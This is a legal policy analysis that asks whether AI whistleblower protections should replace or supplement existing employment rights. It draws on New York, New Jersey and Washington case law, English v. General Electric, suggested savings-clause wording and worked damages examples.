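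## Should AI disclosure rules replace existing employment rights or supplement them?

A whistleblower system includes a right not to be punished, a channel for reports and a remedy, and legislators can decide separately whether to make each one specific to AI. In the EU, the right and the remedy come from general whistleblower law, but the AI Office's reporting tool deals only with AI. California's SB 53 created an AI-specific right for safety staff but kept the penalty of up to $10,000 that applies to employers in every industry.

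The reporting channel benefits most from being specialised. An official who receives a report that a model can plan cyberattacks has to understand the test results and store them securely. A judge in a retaliation case mostly has to work out why a manager dismissed someone, and that task is much the same whether the employer is an AI company or a bank. Congress divided the work this way for nuclear power. It made one agency responsible for nuclear safety and gave retaliation complaints to the Labor Department, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *English v. General Electric Co* (1990). A judge may still need expert evidence to decide whether a researcher's belief in a danger was reasonable, but courts regularly hear such evidence in medical and engineering cases.

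### Four arrangements

Legislators can combine AI rules with existing employment rights in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Right and remedy | Channel | Closest example | A worker whom the AI law's definitions leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive AI regime | AI law only | AI office | None of the AI laws passed so far | May have no protection |
| AI regime added to existing rights | AI law and existing law | AI office or existing agencies | California and Illinois | Keeps existing rights |
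| Stronger general law, no AI regime | General law | Existing agencies | New York's section 740 | Has the same rights as everyone else |
| Specialist AI channel attached to general rights | General law | AI office, alongside other recipients | European Union | Has the same rights as everyone else |

If an AI law replaces existing rights, how much protection workers lose depends on how broadly it replaces them. Suppose the law protects employees but not contractors, and a freelance tester in New York reports a dangerous model. If the law replaces other rights only for the workers it covers, she can still rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law. If it replaces them for every report about AI, neither law protects her.

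Workers are more likely to lose whistleblower rights through a clause that few people notice, or a judge's decision that a new remedy makes an old one unnecessary, than through an open proposal to remove those rights, which few politicians would make.

### New York's waiver clause

From 1984 to 2019, New York's general whistleblower law, section 740, preserved workers' rights under every other law and contract unless they sued under section 740 itself. Under subdivision 7, a worker who did so gave up any claims she could have made under other laws, contracts, collective agreements or the common law.

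Judges applied the exception strictly. According to a later New York state court opinion, the state's highest court held in *Reddington v. Staten Island University Hospital* (2008) that simply starting a lawsuit triggered the waiver. Roberta Hayes had sued the same hospital under section 740 and for breach of contract, then tried to drop the section 740 claim. The New York Appellate Division held in *Hayes v. Staten Island University Hospital* (2007) that dropping it did not undo the waiver. The hospital's appeal concerned two contract claims, one of them based on an implied contract. An AI worker who relied on a company's written promise not to retaliate might have lost a contract claim in the same way.

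The exchange was often bad for the worker. Proskauer's *New York’s Whistleblower Protection Law Is Dramatically Expanded* (2021) explains that a worker suing under section 740 then had to prove an actual violation, had no right to a jury, and could recover back pay but not compensatory or punitive damages. So she might give up a good contract claim for a weak statutory one, and find out only later that her report did not qualify.

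The waiver applied only to claims about the same retaliation, as Pospis Law's *Court Clarifies Limited Scope of Whistleblower Law's Waiver Provision* (2014) explains. In a case against the pharmacy chain Duane Reade, an appeals court let a worker pursue a claim that the company had illegally placed cameras in staff restrooms. But workers who had already sued under section 740 could not bring a retaliation claim under New York City's law, according to a 2014 ruling reproduced by FindLaw.

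Bills to remove the waiver failed in three legislative sessions before one became law in 2019. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S2736* (2019) describes its purpose as "eliminating a disincentive for whistleblowers". The drafters only had to delete the waiver, because the sentence preserving other rights had been in the statute since 1984. An AI worker in New York can now sue under section 740 and for breach of contract in the same case.

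### New Jersey's narrower reading

New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act has almost the same clause, but the New Jersey Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Young v. Schering Corp* (1995). William Young, a veterinarian who directed research at a drug company, had objected to spending research money on an animal drug that he expected regulators to reject. The company dismissed him in August 1988, and the two sides disputed why.

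Young sued under the Act and added several other claims. The company argued that he had waived all the others by suing under the Act. The court disagreed, holding that legislators had not meant to make workers choose between a whistleblower claim and unrelated claims. Young could pursue his claims that the company owed him severance pay and that a manager had lied about him to prospective employers. He could not pursue his court-made claim for wrongful dismissal, because it concerned the same alleged retaliation as his claim under the Act.

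This reading of a badly written clause is sensible, but it still left Young worse off. Lower courts rejected his claim under the Act because he had only disagreed with the company's lawful research decisions. By bringing that claim, he had also waived his claim under court-made law, so he had no remedy for the alleged retaliation. An AI researcher who objects to a dangerous but lawful release could make the same mistake, since she may not know which law covers her objection until a judge decides.

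New Jersey's waiver lists state laws but not federal ones, so a worker there could probably combine a claim under the Act with one under a future federal AI law. New York's old clause referred to any other "law", which gave employers more room to argue that workers had waived their federal claims too.

### When one remedy rules out another

Even without a waiver clause, a new statute can weaken workers' court-made right to sue over a firing that violates public policy. Some judges have refused to hear such claims when a statute already offers a remedy. Courts in Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, took this approach for about a decade.

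The Washington Supreme Court's *Rose v. Anderson Hay and Grain Company* (2015) reviews earlier cases. In *Korslund* (2005), workers said they had lost their jobs after reporting safety violations and fraud at the Hanford nuclear site. The court rejected their public-policy claim because the federal nuclear whistleblower law offered an adequate remedy. In *Cudney* (2011), it rejected the claim of a man who had reported a manager for driving a company car while drunk, because state safety law protected such reports. A claim could fail on this ground even if the worker could no longer use the statutory remedy.

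The case of Charles Rose, a truck driver, showed how harsh this rule could be. Rose said his employer had told him to falsify his records and drive more than the federal limit of 60 hours a week, and had fired him when he refused. He sued under the federal trucking law, which required him to complain to the Labor Department first. He had not done so, and by the time a federal court dismissed his case, the 180-day deadline for complaining had passed. State courts then rejected his public-policy claim because the trucking law offered an adequate remedy, even though he could no longer use it.

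The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision and abandoned the adequacy test. Judges now ask whether legislators meant the statutory remedy to be exclusive. The majority reasoned that the old test had protected no legitimate interest of employers, since the trucking law already barred them from firing a driver for obeying it. The test had also left workers unsure whether their claims would "slip through the cracks".

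The dissent's argument is more serious than that criticism suggests. The dissenting judge wrote that the public-policy claim exists to protect the public, not an individual's job. If a statute already protects the public well enough, judges have no reason to add a second remedy. But Rose's refusal to drive while tired protected other motorists just as much whether or not he filed the right form. A statute protects the public less well if employers can expect some claims to fail over a missed deadline.

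Under the old test, a company's internal reporting channel could defeat a worker's claim. *Rickman v. Premera Blue Cross*, a Washington Supreme Court decision, describes how lower courts had dismissed an employee's claim because they considered the company's internal channel an adequate way to promote the public policy at stake. California and Illinois require large AI developers to set up such channels, and a court that followed this reasoning could treat a measure meant to help workers as a substitute for their right to sue. The Washington Supreme Court rejected the test in *Rose*, which it decided on the same day as *Rickman*.

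In a third case decided that day, about financial reporting, the court held that neither the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nor the Dodd-Frank Act prevented a worker from bringing a public-policy claim, according to Justia's *Becker v. Comm'y Health Sys., Inc*. A Washington AI worker who reports that an employer lied to investors about safety tests may therefore have both federal and state claims. Workers in states that still use an adequacy test are at greater risk of losing their public-policy claims if a new AI law does not mention their other rights.

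### English v. General Electric

Federal law can also displace state law. The case of Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, tested how far it can do so. In 1984 she complained to the company and the nuclear regulator that colleagues were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When nothing changed, she left uranium contamination on a table, marked it with red tape and showed her supervisor a few days later that it was still there. The company accused her of knowingly failing to clean it up, moved her to other work and eventually ended her employment.

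English complained to the Labor Department under the federal nuclear whistleblower law. A judge at the department found that General Electric had broken the law, but the department dismissed her complaint because she had missed a 30-day deadline. She then sued under state law for intentional infliction of emotional distress, alleging among other things that the company had put her under constant surveillance and isolated her from her colleagues.

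General Electric argued that the federal law barred her state claim. It said that if whistleblowers used the federal procedure, regulators would learn of violations and the government could better promote nuclear safety. It also pointed out that Congress had set short deadlines and had not generally authorised punitive damages, and argued that a state lawsuit would undermine both choices.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected these arguments. It held that a detailed federal procedure did not by itself displace state remedies, and that Congress had not clearly shown that it intended to displace them. The justices saw "some force" in the argument that workers might bypass the federal route, but noted that much retaliation follows a report to a federal agency, so the government would often already know about the danger. They also doubted that many workers would give up a federal claim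 just because a state one was available.

The decision is reassuring for AI workers, but it would not protect every state law equally. The justices held that a state law intrudes on federal control of nuclear safety if it directly and substantially affects safety decisions. They found that a claim for emotional distress did not, although it might make retaliation more expensive. North Carolina also had not created the claim for reasons of nuclear safety. Similarly, California's section 1102.5 covers every industry and was not written to address AI risks. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is more vulnerable to preemption because legislators wrote it to reduce those risks.

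The nuclear law also had no express preemption clause. If a federal AI law has one, as the draft Great American AI Act does, a court will start with the clause's wording, and *English* will help workers less.

*English* held that Congress had left states free to provide a remedy, but it does not require them to provide one. A trial judge had already rejected English's separate claim for wrongful dismissal under North Carolina law, and English did not appeal that ruling. In *Korslund*, Washington's judges later refused a public-policy claim because of the same federal nuclear law that had not displaced English's other claim.

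### What a savings clause has to cover

A savings clause can prevent each of these problems, but one general sentence may not be enough. When *Korslund* was decided, the nuclear law already stated that it did not "expand, diminish, or otherwise affect" workers' other rights. Washington's judges still rejected the claim, because they were deciding how far their own court-made rule extended. The table gives suggested wording for each problem.

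| How a worker could lose a right | Wording that would preserve it |
|---|---|
| Suing under the AI law waives other claims | "Bringing a claim under this Act does not waive any other claim." |
| A judge decides that the AI law's remedy is adequate | "These remedies are not exclusive, and their adequacy is no ground for refusing a claim under common law." |
| An employer argues that federal law has displaced state protection | "This Act does not preempt any state law that protects workers who make disclosures." |
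| An employer argues that workers outside the AI law were meant to have no rights | "People whom this Act does not cover keep all their existing rights." |

The second sentence belongs mainly in a state law, because Congress generally cannot tell state judges which court-made claims to recognise. Congress can still influence their decisions. In *Rose*, the majority relied on a clause in the trucking law under which nothing in the relevant section "preempts or diminishes" other protections against retaliation.

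California's SB 53 preserves existing rights and adds its remedies to those available under other laws, which addresses most of these problems. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending in both houses of Congress, has no such clause, and its ban on contractual waivers protects only the rights it creates. By contrast, the *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill on AI used to support clinical decisions, contains whistleblower protections and a separate section headed "Non-preemption".

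A savings clause preserves only workers' existing rights. If a state's general law does not protect warnings about dangers that break no law, the clause will not add that protection. It also does not stop legislators from weakening the general law later.

### What a dismissed researcher could recover

Suppose an AI company fires a researcher for reporting a danger, and she loses $600,000 in pay after subtracting what she earns elsewhere. She has three possible claims:

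1. A federal AI law modelled on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act doubles her back pay, which makes this claim worth $1.2 million.
2. A state law compensates her for the lost pay and adds a $10,000 penalty, for a total of $610,000.
3. Her employment contract promises that the company will not retaliate, and a breach entitles her to the $600,000 she lost.

The three claims add up to $2.41 million, but she cannot collect that much because all three include the same $600,000 in lost pay, and courts do not compensate a person twice for one loss. She can recover the lost pay once, plus any extra that a particular law provides.

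Under an exclusive regime, she has only the federal claim. Under an elective regime, like New York's before 2019, she must choose one claim at the start and give up the others. Under a cumulative regime, she can bring all three. The table excludes interest and legal fees, and assumes that a court would award the state penalty on top of the doubled back pay.

| Which claims would succeed | Exclusive | Elective, federal claim chosen | Elective, state claim chosen | Cumulative |
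|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $610,000 | $1,210,000 |
| State and contract only | $0 | $0 | $610,000 | $610,000 |
| Contract only | $0 | $0 | $0 | $600,000 |

If all her claims succeed, cumulative rights give her only $10,000 more than an exclusive regime. They help her mainly if her federal claim fails, which could happen because she missed a deadline, as English did, or because a court decided that the company had responded appropriately to the danger. If her contract claim still succeeded, she would recover at least $600,000 under a cumulative regime and nothing under an exclusive one.

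A fallback claim is valuable even before anyone knows which claims will succeed. Suppose her federal claim has a 50% chance of success and, if it fails, her state claim has a 40% chance. Ignoring the penalty and the contract, an exclusive regime is worth $600,000 to her on average (0.5 × $1.2 million). A cumulative regime is worth $720,000, because it adds a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) of recovering $600,000.

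Preventing double recovery is fairly simple. If an arbitrator has already awarded a worker $600,000 under the contract, a court that later awards $1.2 million in doubled back pay under the federal law can subtract the first payment. Writing this rule into the law would keep an employer from arguing that the first payment left no back pay to double.

If the company owed her $50,000 in severance no matter why it dismissed her, she should receive that in addition. The company would owe the severance even without retaliation, which is why Young could still pursue his severance claim in New Jersey.

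### The case for a separate regime

People who want AI-specific rules can point to Congress's long record of writing whistleblower laws for particular sectors. Luskin's examples include the 1978 law for nuclear workers, a 1989 law for federal employees and a later one for airlines. A separate AI law can use terms that people in the industry understand and send reports to officials who know the technology.

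AI disclosure rules can also be easier to find and use than a patchwork of older rules. LawAI stresses that a reporting system has to be widely known and "psychologically easy to use", as well as legally available.

The best argument for making such a law exclusive is that it could help protect secrets. If only one office could lawfully receive sensitive reports, companies would know where their information might go, and the government could concentrate its security there. LawAI suggests that this might partly answer companies' concerns about trade secrets. General Electric's argument about regulators also supports exclusivity, because an agency learns more about an industry when it receives every report.

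Yet these benefits come mostly from a specialist office and a clear law, and a worker can have both without losing her other rights. The federal laws for railways and trucking already require an agency to set up a process for receiving reports of security problems, according to LawAI. The trucking law, which Rose relied on, expressly preserves other protections. Legislators can likewise limit where a worker may send trade secrets without limiting which laws she may sue under after her employer fires her.

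Exclusivity also provides certainty only if the law's boundaries are clear. New York has a separate whistleblower law for health care. National Law Review's *New York Resolves Uncertainty Over Whistleblower Waiver And Scope Issues* (2008) reports that the court in *Reddington* limited that law to employees who treat patients, so it did not cover an administrator who complained about patient care. SB 53 could produce similar disputes about which AI workers are responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents. Under an exclusive regime, a worker who lost such a dispute would have no other protection to rely on.

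### The case for keeping every right

Cumulative rights are useful mainly because new laws contain mistakes and people make mistakes in using them. Connecticut's AI law, for instance, seems to have a drafting error in its list of people who may receive a report. A Connecticut worker who reports a violation of law can still rely on the state's general statute. If the AI law had replaced that statute, such an error could have left her with no protection until legislators corrected it.

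English and Rose both had serious complaints that failed under federal law for procedural reasons. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create a similar risk, because workers would have to complain to the Labor Department within 90 days. A state claim with a longer deadline, such as New York's two years, would help people who spent those months looking for another job or trying to settle with their employer.

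Existing rights can also cover subjects that a new law leaves out. For example, the 2025 federal bill does not cover breaches of state AI laws. Gitau and colleagues warn of a "perverse situation" in which a federal AI law protects workers less than some state laws do.

Replacing existing rights would also put workers at risk if the AI law were later repealed. AI rules are new and politically contested, and the safety duties in the Great American AI Act draft would expire after three years. If Congress or a state repealed an AI law that only supplemented existing rights, workers would still have the rights they had before. If the law had replaced them, workers would have to argue that the old rights had revived, and an employer could dispute that in the first whistleblower's case.

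The case for supplementing existing rights is weaker where those rights are poor. A San Francisco researcher outside the safety team gains little from keeping California Labor Code section 1102.5 if she wants to warn about a danger that breaks no law. Making new rights cumulative with existing ones would leave that gap in place.

### The case for a stronger general law

A general whistleblower law does not need to define who counts as an AI worker. SpaceX, for example, builds rockets and also owns xAI. A general law that covers serious dangers would protect a rocket engineer there who learns that a model is dangerous, as well as a hospital technician who finds that a diagnostic system misses tumours. It would also protect people at a company whose efficient training methods keep it below the computing threshold in the state AI laws.

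New York has come closest to this model with the 2022 amendments to section 740. Proskauer notes that they broadened who may report and what they may report, and prohibited employers from threatening to report workers or their relatives to the immigration authorities. Legislators adopted this prohibition for all workers, but it could help the many AI researchers on visas more than a rule written about AI models would.

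New York passed its original whistleblower law in 1984, and apart from a 2019 amendment, attempts to strengthen it failed until 2021. Employers in every industry have a reason to oppose a broader law, whereas an AI bill affects far fewer employers and attracts more attention. Legislators who wait for general reform may leave AI workers without protection for years, although an AI-specific law could reduce the pressure for general reform.

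A general law also does little to make anyone act on a report. New York's section 740 does not require companies to set up an anonymous channel, and the officials who receive a report may not understand it. Adding a specialist AI channel to the general law addresses this weakness, because an office with technical staff would receive reports about AI. AI workers would have the same rights as other workers.

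California's Attorney General already runs a whistleblower hotline for all industries and must refer calls to the appropriate authority, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The institute wants the Attorney General and the state's emergency office to have access to specialised expertise. If California also extended section 1102.5 to reports of serious dangers that break no law, it would need much less of SB 53's separate whistleblower chapter. It could keep the rules on anonymous channels, which SB 53 guarantees only to covered employees, and open those channels to every worker.

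### Duplicate litigation

Employers can fairly object that cumulative rights may force them to defend the same decision several times. Six years after English left General Electric, for example, the Supreme Court sent her state claim against the company back to the lower courts, and the Labor Department had still not resolved part of her federal complaint.

Better procedure would solve much of this. A worker can usually bring federal and state claims in the same federal lawsuit if they arise from the same facts, so witnesses testify only once. But many federal laws, including the proposed AI law, require her to complain to the Labor Department first. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting outside evaluators go straight to court where the department's procedure does not suit them. Congress could give the same option to any worker with related state claims.

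If legislators want workers to choose a single remedy, they can delay the choice until after the verdict. The researcher in the example could then bring all her claims together and take the largest award, $1.2 million. She would lose the $10,000 state penalty but keep nearly all the protection of having other claims if one failed. New York mistakenly required workers to choose when they filed a lawsuit, before they could know which claims had merit.

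### Conflicting standards and confused workers

Overlapping laws may require a worker to prove different things. One might protect her if her report contributed to her dismissal, while another requires the report to have been the main reason. This complicates a trial, but an employer can usually comply with both laws by not retaliating. Conflicts are more likely over secrets, for example if a state law protects a disclosure that a federal rule on classified information forbids. Legislators can resolve those conflicts with specific exceptions and leave the other protections in place.

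Workers have more reason to complain about the complexity. Few people would guess, for instance, that in California a report to the emergency office may or may not be protected depending on whether it concerns a violation or only a danger. An exclusive law would give workers fewer rules to learn, but a wrong guess would hurt them more because they would have no second law to rely on.

A better solution is to provide one reporting route that is always safe. Legislators could name an office and specify that a confidential report to it counts as a report to an approved recipient under all of the state's whistleblower laws. Reports sent elsewhere would keep any protection they already have. The notice to employees would then only need to give the office's contact details, explain that reasonable concerns about serious danger qualify, and state the earliest deadline for complaining about retaliation.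 Workers would need to know about their other rights only if their employer punished them, and by then they should have a lawyer.
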